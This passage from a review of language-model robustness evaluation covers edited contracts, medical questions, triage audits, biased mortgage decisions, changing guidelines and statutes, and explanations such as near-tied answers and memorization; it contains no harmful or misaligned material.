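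A larger experiment gives better evidence that the models use the surrounding text. The same six models recovered the hidden clause 87% of the time across 119 commercial contracts, most of them filed in 2026. A language model then sorted the clauses by whether they followed the usual market or legal default. Accuracy was 93.6% on clauses that followed the default and 59.8% on clauses that went against it. These rates imply that only about 22 of the 119 clauses were unusual. A model that only reproduced standard terms would have scored close to zero on those 22, so the models must have used a good deal of information from the surrounding text. They still got about 40% of the unusual clauses wrong, and the five contracts that all six models missed each reversed a default. One was a licence that allowed the holder to sublicense to anyone without permission.

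Arbel and Hoffman also asked three models who should win disputes under 145 newly filed agreements. For each model, they then looked at the disputes that the other two had mostly got wrong without seeing the contract. Showing the contract raised accuracy on these from 26% to 49%. The text clearly helped, but the questions were yes or no, so the models still did no better than chance on the disputes where reading mattered most.

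Tests that only add irrelevant text are also less informative when a model can answer correctly without the evidence. If the right answer is the usual outcome, the model can give it with or without the added text, even if it ignores the contract. Running every question once with the evidence removed would identify these questions. Each one then needs a second version in which the evidence supports a different answer.

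### Medical questions with a different right answer

In a study published in *JAMA Network Open* in August 2025, Bedi and colleagues changed the correct answers to medical exam questions without altering the patient cases, by replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers".

*Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) includes a question about a 50-kilogram patient with a suspected blood clot in the lungs. The question gives a target concentration of heparin, a drug that prevents clotting, and the volume it spreads through. The right first dose is 60 × 50 × 0.5 = 1,500 units. If "None of the other answers" replaces "1,500 units", a model that can do the calculation should choose the new option, but a model that only recognises the familiar question and answer no longer has that answer to choose.

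This design also introduces an unfamiliar format. Exam questions usually ask for the best option available, but the new version requires the model to reject every specific option. This problem is greatest when the question asks for the "most likely" diagnosis, because the second-best diagnosis may still be defensible. A model could reason well about the patient and still be marked wrong because it treats the task as choosing the best diagnosis listed.

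To separate the two explanations, a tester could replace a wrong option with "None of the other answers", so that the original answer stays correct. If accuracy still falls, the phrase is disrupting the model. If accuracy holds but the model almost never chooses the phrase when it is the correct answer, the model may be avoiding it. Changing the patient's weight from 50 kilograms to 100 would test reasoning better, because the correct dose becomes 3,000 units, which is already among the options.

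In a September 2026 study, Purkayastha and colleagues asked models to write edits of this kind. Six models answered 150 medical exam questions. Each model then had to make the smallest realistic change to the case that would make a specified other option correct, and answer its own edited question. MedGemma-27B produced one of the successful edits, the change of weight in the heparin question.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Valid edits |
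|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 87.1% | 63.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 82.9% | 25.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 81.6% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 79.4% | 24.7% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 71.9% | 10.7% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 55.0% | 18.0% |

Only 228 of the 900 attempts (25.3%) were valid. In 385 of the failures, the model changed the case but the answer didn't change to the target. For example, GPT-4o mini tried to change the answer to a question about a bowel disease by making the male patient female. Another 175 changed too much of the case, and 104 asserted the new answer without changing the facts to support it.

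Despite the low rate, the models might still catch a material change that someone else had made, because writing a good edit is a separate skill from responding to one. The target was also the first option that differed from the model's answer, and some options may be impossible to make correct with a small change. On the other hand, a model could pass with a poor edit by wrongly giving the target answer, since no clinician had decided what the new answer should be. GPT-4o mini judged whether the edits were plausible in 837 of the 900 attempts and MedGemma-27B judged the other 63, so all the judgments came from two of the models under test.

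### Demographic prefixes and repeat-run noise

Purkayastha and colleagues also tested an edit that was meant to leave the correct answer unchanged. They put a short phrase giving the patient's race and sex before each question, in six versions, and compared each response with the one given without the phrase. The response changed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons (20.3%).

The researchers didn't subtract the rate at which answers change between runs of the same question. The models ran at temperature 0.7, and the comparison used one answer without a prefix and one with each prefix. If a model gives its usual answer on 90% of runs and one alternative on the rest, two runs of the same question will differ 18% of the time. The 20.3% could therefore be mostly random variation. The archive contains ten repeated runs of each question, enough to check this.

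Some of the remaining changes may be reasonable responses to a garbled case. When a question didn't open with an age that the program could reuse, the prefix gave the patient's age as 45. One question about a 25-year-old woman with double vision therefore opened with a 45-year-old white man. On that question, MedGemma-27B changed its diagnosis from one typical of multiple sclerosis to a tumour under four of the six prefixes. Age and sex both affect the likelihood of multiple sclerosis, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of race.

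The results for individual models don't match the overall figure either. They range from 16.0% for MedGemma-27B to 59.3% for OpenBioLLM-8B and average 36.0%. Each model contributed the same number of comparisons, so the average should equal the overall figure, and the paper doesn't explain why it doesn't. GPT-4o mini also flagged 3,128 explanations for signs of stereotypes, but it categorized 1,932 of them as "Other", and no clinician checked any of the flags. The flags could help a reviewer decide what to read first, but they don't give a usable rate of bias.

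### Loans, economic figures and insurance

The closest financial counterpart is the loan scenario from Chun and Elkins. When the applicant's credit score rose above the minimum, the models almost always gave the right new decision. This is an easy case because it only requires comparing one number with one threshold.

Larsen and colleagues tested questions about company accounts by editing only cells that the answer didn't use. The same method could edit cells that the answer does use, and the program could then recompute the answer. In the small table from the previous section, raising 2024 revenue from 500 to 530 would raise gross profit from 210 to 240 and its growth from 40% to 60%. A model that still answered 40% would have failed to use the new figure.

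*Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (Aarnes and Setty, 2026) reports a related test on fact-checking, in which some claims concern economic statistics. In one example, the claim that American unemployment fell to 3.5% in February 2020 is changed to say that it fell to six percent. The evidence still gives 3.5%, so the correct verdict changes from true to false.

After extra training on unedited claims, Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, judged 95.8% of the true claims correctly but only 8.7% of the false versions. It had apparently learned to accept a claim that resembled the evidence without checking the number. When the training also included edited claims, it judged 93.2% of the true claims and 97.7% of the false versions correctly, so a test with only the original claims would have ranked the model trained on unedited claims higher.

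GPT-5.4 Pro judged 78.1% of the true claims and 74.0% of the false versions correctly. The second figure depends heavily on one questionable edit, in which the numbers were replaced with "#" signs and the result was labelled false. GPT-5.4 Pro called these claims false in only 17.0% of cases, but such claims arguably can't be checked. Without that edit, its score on the false versions would be about 87%, higher than on the true originals. A model that tended to answer "false" would also score higher on the false versions, so the two scores need to be reported together.

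Insurance rules are harder because exceptions can have exceptions. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested models on an invented construction policy and a fictional law for spacecraft crews. Under the crew law, a pilot needs 500 flight hours and a licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt unless the mission is orbital, and anyone with 1,000 flight hours is always exempt. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 rejected a 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence on every run, although that person qualifies. It got 7 of the 68 crew cases wrong, and when each of those 7 was run ten more times, it never answered correctly.

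By April, the model offered under the same name gave the wrong answer in only about one of the 68 cases. On the insurance policy, GPT-5.4 went from 56 of 58 correct to all 58 over the same period, with the same prompt. That two-case improvement could be chance, but the change from 70 failed runs to mostly correct answers could not. A bank or insurer that tests a rented model one month can't assume the results still apply the next.

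Simpson and colleagues work for Aethis, which is deploying the rule engine they compare with the models. The engine scored 100% because it ran the same coded rules that produced the answer key, much as the Prolog program did in the tax study. On a harder set of 20 insurance cases, GPT-5.4 matched the engine's score, and three other model configurations missed one case each.

The researchers also tried to fix the March failures by prompting the model to consider each exemption independently. Wrongful rejections fell from 7 to 4, but wrongful approvals rose from 0 to 20, and accuracy dropped from 90% to 65%. If the test had included only people who qualify under an exemption, the new prompt would have appeared to improve accuracy.

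## Evidence from real users and real records

Researchers chose how each case would vary in the experiments with edited cases, but in ordinary use inputs vary because new users arrive, medical charts grow and legislatures amend statutes. Data from this use show how much inputs vary, but they seldom contain two versions of the same case, and often nobody has established the correct answer.

### Shifts in real chatbot prompts

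In LENS (April 2026), Seegmiller and Preum measured natural variation in WildChat, a collection of a million prompts that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. They sorted the English prompts by date, place (such as California or Tokyo) and type of user (how early the user appeared and how much they wrote). They then trained models on the prompts and replies from one period, place or group and tested them on prompts from another. They tested 192 such shifts with 81 models, trained from three base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters.

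Their most sensitive measure of the size of a shift was MAUVE, a score designed for evaluating machine-written text. A program turns each prompt into an embedding, sorts the embeddings into clusters, and finds the share of each set of prompts that falls in each cluster. Call these shares P for the training prompts and Q for the new ones. The program mixes them in every proportion, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, and plots the points

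x = exp(−c × KL(Q‖R)), y = exp(−c × KL(P‖R))

KL(Q‖R) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when R matches Q and grows as the two differ more. c is a fixed constant. The score is the area under the curve, which is 1 for identical sets and close to 0 for sets that share no clusters.

| Shift | MAUVE | Comparisons lost | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random samples of the same prompts | 0.96 | – | – |
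| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

For each shift, Seegmiller and Preum also trained a second model on prompts from the new population. GPT-4o then compared the two models' answers to 100 prompts and picked the better one or declared a tie. The second model won an average of 73% of these comparisons, which the abstract reports as a "73% average loss". This figure doesn't measure a fall in accuracy, because the losing answers could all have been correct or all wrong.

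By MAUVE, user groups differed less than time periods did, yet the models lost about twice as often when the user group changed. The study's design may explain part of this. In the time comparisons, both models trained on earlier months, so they shared much of their training data, whereas in the group comparisons they trained on different people's prompts. Some heavy users also sent the same template repeatedly, so the second model may have trained on near-copies of its test prompts. In the time comparisons, losses tended to rise as the gap in months grew and MAUVE fell. MAUVE therefore looks useful for tracking one service over time, but not for predicting which kind of shift will hurt performance most.

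The prompts were also general requests, such as those for stories and image descriptions. A bank that fine-tunes a small model on its current customers' messages has reason to retest the model when the bank gains new customers. LENS doesn't measure how many lending decisions would change.

### The same question with the whole medical record

Medical records allow a closer comparison with the padding experiments. In *ObGynLongBench*, Xiang, Bao and colleagues (2026) took 1,500 decisions from the real records of 976 pregnant patients at one hospital and derived each correct answer from a textbook or guideline rule. They asked each multiple-choice question three times: with only the relevant facts, with all the records from the day of the decision, and with the full record up to that point. The full records averaged about 31,000 tokens and included hundreds of laboratory results.

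| Model | Relevant facts only | Same-day records | Full record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.1% | 67.1% | 68.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.8% | 61.2% | 64.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.4% | 62.3% | 64.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.5% | 58.5% | 59.8% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 64.0% | 48.1% | 41.3% |

All 17 models were less accurate with the full record than with the selected facts, by 7.6 to 22.7 points. The average loss was much larger than that of most models when Zhang, Koyejo and Yang put 10,000 tokens of gibberish before an exam question. Finding the necessary facts among hundreds of others in a pregnancy record is probably harder for a model than ignoring gibberish that leaves the question intact. In 14 of the 17 models, accuracy was higher with the full record than with the shorter same-day records, so for most models the extra material helped more than it hurt. The best-performing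 approach had the model work out what it needed to know before searching the record.

Errors also clustered by patient. Among 240 patients with two decisions each, most models were more likely to get the second decision wrong if they had got the first wrong. Because of this clustering, which average accuracy doesn't show, some patients would get poor advice throughout a pregnancy.

The percentages probably understate what a hospital could achieve in December 2026. The team tested the cheaper, faster versions of the commercial models, and turned reasoning off for the open and medical models because it often exceeded the text limit.

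Exam scores are a poor guide to how well a model handles real medical records. *Osler* (2026) describes models that choose among fixed options and do well on medical exams but badly on real clinical notes. In the same paper, training a model on real notes and records greatly improved its results on records but lowered its accuracy on seven sets of clinical questions by 2 to 4 points. A hospital that chose between the two versions by their scores on those questions would have picked the one that did worse on records.

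*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) adds that a licensing exam scores a single reply as final, while a clinician would question the model over several turns before deciding. The exam therefore doesn't measure the effect of the person using the model.

### When people use the model

Bean and colleagues measured that effect in a randomized study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. They gave 1,298 members of the public written medical scenarios from a set of ten and asked what the condition might be and where to seek care. Participants used one of three 2024 models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any other source they liked.

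| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than people using their own sources. The gap of about 60 points in naming conditions is far larger than the effect of tone or typing errors in the rewording experiments, but it reflects a different kind of failure. Participants often left out details the model needed and often failed to pick the right suggestion from its reply. A perturbation test that starts with a complete message and scores the model's answer can't detect either problem.

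The participants were acting out written cases, so they couldn't notice a symptom that the text hadn't mentioned. People who are really ill may describe their symptoms better or worse than the participants did. Newer models may also generate better questions.

Users don't always volunteer the context that an answer depends on, so one possible remedy is for the assistant to ask for it. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 130 people compared an assistant that did this with the model it was built from, and preferred the one that asked. But preference is weak evidence of better advice. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), 802 American adults used a chatbot to prepare for medical appointments, and their ratings were not significantly correlated with clinicians' ratings. Both groups in that trial used a chatbot, so it doesn't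 show whether using one helped.

The results look better when the user is a clinician. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) cites a deployment by OpenAI and Penda Health in which clinicians using a language model made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. This is compatible with Bean and colleagues' result, because a clinician knows which findings to report and can reject a bad suggestion.

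### Audits of deployed health assistants

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health assistant for the public, in January 2026. The following month, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reported how it handled 60 cases written by clinicians. Each case had 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether family or friends had played down the symptoms. In 33 of 64 responses to emergency cases (51.6%), the assistant advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours rather than going to an emergency department.

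That figure comes from only four cases covering two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The asthma cases produced 28 of the 33 errors. In another 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, the assistant never underestimated the urgency. The audit found a serious weakness in particular cases but can't show that the assistant would miss half of all emergencies.

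Relatives' reassurance changed the advice mainly where two levels of urgency were both defensible. In those cases, the share of responses that shifted rose from 3.3% to 13.3%, although 30 of the 32 shifted responses were still clinically acceptable. This resembles the results of the framing experiments, in which added context had the most effect when no firm rule determined the decision.

In one non-urgent case, similar to the sore-throat message at the start, a 24-year-old has had a sore throat for three days, has a temperature of 99.5°F, and can eat and drink. When the case included a negative strep test and a normal blood count, the assistant advised staying at home all 16 times. Without those results, it advised 13 times that the patient see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which the audit counted as an error. But the results were part of the reason for staying at home, so removing them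 may have changed the right answer.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on six general models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They used one version of each of the 60 cases and varied the wording and the answer format.

| Wording | Answer | Correct, all cases | Emergencies rated too low |
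|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Like a patient's message | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Like a patient's message | One of four letters | 84.4% | 20.8% |

With the same patient-style message, the rate of apparent misses fell by more than half when the models had to answer by choosing a letter. Most of the free-text answers did more than advise waiting. For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, the models told the patient to check their glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to an emergency department if the levels were high or they couldn't check. Two language models acting as judges often had to reduce this advice to a single category, and they scored it as "within 24 to 48 hours".

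This weakens the claim that half of emergencies go unrecognized, but it doesn't prove the advice was safe, because a patient might wait for a clinic appointment instead of checking. The team collected free-text and letter answers separately, so some of the difference may be a real change of advice. They also had no access to ChatGPT Health itself. It had made one error on the single version of these four cases that the team used. The most useful next test would supply scripted replies to the model's questions and score its final recommendation.

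Records of real conversations contain real cases rather than invented ones, but they usually lack confirmed answers to check the advice against. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* covers 116,890 completed sessions with Symptomate, a public symptom checker, between January and August 2025. The logs include the symptoms, the advice and what users said they would do next, but no confirmed diagnosis, so nobody can tell from them how often the advice was right. Users also chose between a questionnaire and a language-model chat, so any difference between the two may reflect who chose each one.

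Expert review can supply some of the missing judgments. In *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot*, researchers had a separate model, Mistral Medium, screen every conversation with a chatbot about Parkinson's disease. People then read the conversations that it flagged or that users had complained about, and referred the riskier ones to neurologists. This screening makes it practical to review thousands of conversations, but experts must also read a random sample of the remaining conversations to estimate how many errors it misses.

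### Mortgage decisions on real applications

Paired edits can also be applied to real records, which keeps much of the control of an experiment. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) did this with 8,373 American mortgage applications from 2023, all from neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. They made a second version of each application with the same applicant income, debts and loan, but with data from a mostly White neighbourhood of similar income in the same metropolitan area. The two versions differed in neighbourhood income relative to the metropolitan area and in the minority share of the population.

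The team tested four small open models. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, each model denied the minority-neighbourhood version, averaged over 15 combinations of state and ethnic group.

| Model | No extra instruction | Told to ignore the neighbourhood | Told to act as a fair-lending examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
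| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6 | Near zero | 1.8 |

Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, but 34.0% of the same applications when the neighbourhood was changed to a White one. This gap of 20.6 percentage points was the largest found. The models ran at temperature 0, and ordinary instability in their outputs would probably not favour one neighbourhood so consistently.

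Mistral-7B would have looked almost fair if judged only on its decisions. When it denied both versions of an application from a Hispanic neighbourhood in New York, it gave "Other" as a reason for 51.3% of the minority-neighbourhood versions and 7.7% of the White-neighbourhood versions. An applicant can't correct or dispute "Other", and American rules require lenders to give specific reasons. Llama-Open-Finance-8B cited credit history more often for minority neighbourhoods in several states, although the applications contained no credit information.

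An accuracy test could have missed the problem or even given the model a higher score for it. The real lenders had denied every one of these applications, so a test that used their decisions as the answer key would have counted the extra denials for minority neighbourhoods as correct.

The gap may be a different size at a real lender. The prompt stated the minority share of the neighbourhood, which a lender could leave out, and omitted credit scores and savings, so the models had less relevant information. All four models also received their instructions in a generic format rather than the formats they were trained on, which may have weakened the instruction to ignore the neighbourhood. Small differences in neighbourhood income could also have contributed to the gap. A test that changed only the minority share would separate its effect from that of income.

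The mortgage prompt had no thresholds, unlike Chun and Elkins's loan prompt. This may be why neighbourhood data affected the mortgage decisions while hardship stories barely affected the loan decisions, although the two studies also added very different details.

### Guidelines and statutes that change

A model's answer can become wrong even when the facts of a medical or legal case stay the same. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 721 questions whose answers differ between an older and a newer version of a clinical guideline. GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time and the outdated one 15.1% of the time. GPT-4o chose the current recommendation 45.0% of the time and the outdated one 7.6% of the time, and it answered "I don't know" to 36.7% of the questions. GPT-4o might therefore be safer for a clinic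 that can look up the missing answers.

Accuracy fell gradually for newer guidelines, with no sudden drop at the date when a model's training data ended. Guan and colleagues suggest that recent guidelines appear less often in training data than established ones. A hospital therefore can't assume that a model knows every guideline published before its training data ended.

Giving the model the new guideline helps, but errors remain. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 real revisions, giving them the old recommendation and evidence from its replacement each time. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognized 98.0% of the changes but fully applied only 77.9%. Some gap is inevitable, because a model can hardly apply a change in full without recognizing it, and minor omissions can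 keep an answer from counting as full application. More worryingly, 8.4% of its answers were clinically incorrect even though it had the new evidence.

*NitiBench+* (2026) examined 156,650 Thai court decisions and found that 50.7% cite law that has since changed. A test built from old decisions can therefore mark a model wrong for applying current law, although not every amendment would change the outcome. Only nine of the 53 legal benchmarks in the study record which version of a statute the answer relies on.

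*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested models on real amendments to German law. In one invented case, set in February 2025, a tenant emails an objection to an eviction. The objection is valid because on 1 January the law stopped requiring a signed letter. The table shows how often the models reached the right outcome on 115 questions about changes made after November 2024.

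| Model | Unaided | Web search | Statutes in force on the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | 40.0% | 47.0% | 83.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24.3% | 63.5% | 83.5% to 87.0% |

Many of the questions had only two possible outcomes, so guessing would have scored about 50%. A model that applies the old rule would be expected to score lower, because the researchers chose amendments that change the result. Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored low partly because it declined to answer 22 times when it had no legal texts. The prompt had told models to rely only on the texts provided and to decline if the information was insufficient.

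Web search can also find the wrong version of the law. On questions governed by an older rule, ChatGPT-5.2 was right 49.6% of the time unaided, 46.9% with web search, and 72.6% with statutes filtered by date. Molfetta and colleagues had shown that models do badly when the supplied legal text is wrong. That reliance on the supplied text helps when the system selects the right version, though the questions in this test came from the same database that supplied the filtered statutes.

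### Past markets that the model has already seen

Financial tests often run a trading model on past prices to see what it would have earned. A language model's training data may include which investments went on to do well or badly, information that no investor had at the time. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) calls this look-ahead bias, and warns that a stated cutoff date doesn't guarantee that a model has no later information. Live web searches during the test can also bring in later information.

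*Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) compares a period that the model may remember with a later one. In each, it calculates the excess return over simply buying and holding, then subtracts the first from the second:

α = R(model) − R(buy and hold)

decay = α(later period) − α(earlier period)

If a model earned 30% when buying and holding earned 18%, and later earned 5% when buying and holding earned 9%, its excess return fell from +12 to −4 percentage points, a decay of −16. Remembered prices could explain this, but so could a change in the market or bad luck. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) describes an earlier approach that helps to separate these explanations, in which researchers removed company names from old headlines. If a model's apparent skill depends on the names, its knowledge of the companies is affecting its predictions, and that knowledge may include what happened after the headlines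 appeared.

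## Why the answers change

Most of the experiments recorded that answers changed but did not test why. Several explanations are plausible, and they predict different patterns of error, so the results can sometimes distinguish between them. More than one explanation can also apply to the same change. For example, a synonym may change an answer only because two answers were nearly tied.

### Answers that were nearly tied

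A model that has to choose between two answers in effect scores both and gives the one with the higher score. Call the gap between the scores *m*, and suppose that an edit changes the gap by a random amount that averages zero and has a standard deviation of *s*. The answer flips if the change goes against the leading answer and is larger than the gap. If the changes follow a normal distribution, the chance of this is

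P(flip) = Φ(−m/s)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. With s = 0.5, an answer that leads by 1 flips about 2% of the time, and an answer that leads by 0.2 flips about 34% of the time.

The table applies these rates to 1,000 invented yes-or-no cases, of which the model first gets 700 right.

| Original answer | Cases | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|
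| Right, gap of 0.2 | 100 | 34 | – |
| Wrong, gap of 0.2 | 100 | – | 34 |
| Right, gap of 1 | 600 | 14 | – |
| Wrong, gap of 1 | 200 | – | 5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 48 | 39 |

The edit changes 87 answers but lowers accuracy only from 70% to 69.1%. The 200 near-ties account for 68 of the changes, split evenly between gains and losses. The small net loss comes from the clear-cut cases, where the model has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. Noise that favours neither answer can therefore slightly reduce an accurate model's accuracy.

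Some edits shift the scores towards one answer. Suppose a worried tone moves them by 0.3 on average towards "come in", with the same spread. A "stay at home" answer that led by 0.2 would then flip 58% of the time, compared with 16% for a "come in" answer with the same lead. The chance-of-failure wording had this kind of effect, since nearly all the changes were towards more discouraging advice. Gibberish mostly produced changes in both directions.

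To learn how random shifts turn into flips, Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 19 open models with 802 altered copies of them, many compressed to run on cheaper hardware. The decision in each case was the model's top choice for the next word. Among near-ties, the alterations narrowed the gap about as often as they widened it (the median share was 50.4%). When shifts are this even-handed, and small compared with the spread of gaps, the flip rate is roughly

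flip rate ≈ ρ × E|Δ| / 2

where ρ is the density of decisions with a gap near zero and E|Δ| is the average size of the shift. If ρ is 0.2 per unit of gap and the average shift is 0.4, about 4% of decisions flip. Halving either number halves the flips. The evidence is indirect for present purposes, because Felicio altered the models and left the text alone.

If near-ties also matter for edited text, a model's uncertainty about a question should predict how much its accuracy changes. In the gibberish experiment, Zhang and colleagues found only a modest link, with a rank correlation of 0.21 when they measured uncertainty and the change in accuracy in separate runs. Uncertainty was almost no help in predicting whether accuracy would rise or fall, as the boundary model predicts for noise that favours neither answer.

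A correlation of 0.21 leaves most of the variation unexplained, but the true link is probably stronger. The team had to estimate each question's uncertainty from a few runs, which weakens any correlation. Their measure also captures only uncertainty between right and wrong answers, so a model that alternates between two wrong answers counts as certain. In the boundary model, the result also depends on how strongly an edit pushes, which may be much stronger for some questions than for others with the same gap.

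*Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) reports a closer link between uncertainty and changed answers in a medical model that answers questions about images. When a question whose answer changed under rewording was paired with one whose answer didn't, the model was more uncertain about the former in 82% of cases. Withholding the most uncertain fifth of the answers cut the share that were wrong from 8.6% to 3.3% and the share that flipped from 12.1% to 5.7%. A hospital could send that fifth to a person, but some of the answers that the model gave with more confidence would still flip.

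### Dependence on familiar words

A model's answer is easy to change when its top two options have nearly equal scores, but this doesn't explain why an edit that leaves the correct answer the same shifts the scores at all. One possible reason is that models learn which words tend to accompany which answers, so replacing a word with a synonym weakens the association.

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues tested this in *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (February 2026) by changing vocabulary and grammar separately. Llama 3.3 70B made a lexical version of each question by replacing words with synonyms. For the syntactic version, it kept the words but rearranged the sentence, for instance from active to passive. The 23 models tested include GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1-8B, and even the newest are more than a year old. The table gives the average loss.

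| Test | New words | New sentence structure |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple choice (accuracy) | 7.72 points | 1.64 points |
| SQuAD, finding an answer in a passage (F1) | 3.38 points | 2.72 points |
| AMEGA, open clinical questions (score out of 50) | 1.25 | 0.54 |

Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on surface vocabulary than on grammar. The results on all three tests point in that direction, but most of the evidence for a large difference comes from MMLU, where the edits look unsound. In the published example, the right answer to a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow changes from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". This removes the name of Maslow's theory and makes the question harder, though a student who knew the theory might still guess the answer.

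The SQuAD edits left the answer in the passage unchanged, and on that test vocabulary and syntax edits lowered scores by almost the same amount. The syntax edits may also have been weaker, because they changed only the main clause of a sentence, and only when one of a few transformations fitted. On the clinical test, vocabulary edits significantly lowered the scores of 9 of the 23 models, and syntax edits those of 5. A clinic could reasonably expect vocabulary to matter somewhat more than syntax, but not nearly five times as much.

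Larger models lost more accuracy than smaller ones on MMLU (the correlation between size and loss was 0.84) but less on the clinical test (−0.67). The MMLU correlation is partly a floor effect, because the smallest model got only 13.3% of the original questions right and another got 25.7%. Guessing would give about 25%, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

A model can also choose the right answer because its phrasing is familiar. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), rewriting the options of easy science questions turned 149 of a small model's right answers wrong and 102 of its wrong answers right. Some of the right answers it lost had been short, common terms such as "mutualism", listed beside clumsier alternatives. Some of the gains came from questions whose correct option had originally been awkward. Dependence on wording therefore changes answers in both directions,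 as random noise does, so changes in both directions do not by themselves show which is responsible.

A question's grammar can greatly affect accuracy if the training data link grammar to subject. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) trained versions of OLMo-2, an open model, on synthetic data in which each subject had its own sentence patterns. When a question on one subject used another subject's pattern, accuracy mostly fell by 40 to 60 points. Real text has similar regularities. Statutes, discharge summaries and annual reports each have a characteristic grammar that messages from patients or tenants don't share.

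*Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) found that models diagnosed cases less accurately when the facts were retold in a patient's voice than when they were retold clinically. In one case, 8 of 11 models chose Pick's disease, a form of dementia, from the clinical version, and 8 of 11 chose Lewy body dementia from a version told in a different cultural voice. Larger models were more accurate overall, but the study did not detect a smaller drop in accuracy for them. A retelling changes vocabulary, grammar, order and emphasis at once, so the study can't show which of these changes affected the models' answers.

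### Remembered test questions

If a model has memorized a question and its answer, rewording the question may keep the model from recognizing it and so lower accuracy, but memorization gives no reason for accuracy to rise. It therefore does not explain the many wrong answers that became right in the earlier experiments, or the changed answers on cases that researchers invented for the test, such as the insurance disputes.

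Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, estimated how much memory contributes to medical exam scores by showing twelve models only the answer options and asking them to reconstruct the question. A separate model judged whether each reconstruction matched the original. The best two models, Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, both from mid-2026, reconstructed 26.8% and 25.9% of 2,576 questions, and the weakest reconstructed 9.3%.

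On average, the models were 7.4 points more accurate on the questions they could reconstruct than on the others. Even if that whole advantage came from memory, it would add only about two points to the score of a model that reconstructs 27% of the questions (0.27 × 7.4). For every model, the most common outcome was a right answer to a question it could not reconstruct (56% to 71% of all questions).

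Nananukul and Kejriwal acknowledge that reconstruction is an imperfect sign of memory. A capable model can infer a question from distinctive options, and a model may have seen a question that it cannot reproduce. Questions that are easier to answer may also be easier to reconstruct. The two-point figure is therefore rough, but it makes it unlikely that memorized questions account for most of these models' exam scores.

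Removing the answer options lowered accuracy far more, from an average of 82.3% to 50.9%. Some of that fall is unavoidable, because an exam question may have several defensible answers until the options narrow them down. But a patient's message comes without options, so the lower figure is more relevant to a clinic.

Altered tests can detect memorization more directly if the edit changes the answer. In the heparin question, a model that recalls the published answer will still give 1,500 units after the patient's weight doubles, whereas a model that miscalculates will usually give a different number. Testers should therefore count the wrong answers that match the old key. A fall in accuracy alone is ambiguous. Memorization could explain the losses on the new tax figures in SARA+ and on the changed options in Bedi and colleagues' study, but so could harder sums or an unfamiliar format.

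A model can still benefit from familiarity with a task when a test changes the numbers. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes between seeing the test items themselves in training and seeing many examples of the same task. A model that has seen three arithmetic problems of one type may need to reason to solve a fourth, but after 10,000 it may only need to complete a familiar pattern. Similarly, a model trained on thousands of ordinary theft cases could handle any new sum of money and still fail when an unusual exception applies.

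### Too much weight on the first complaint

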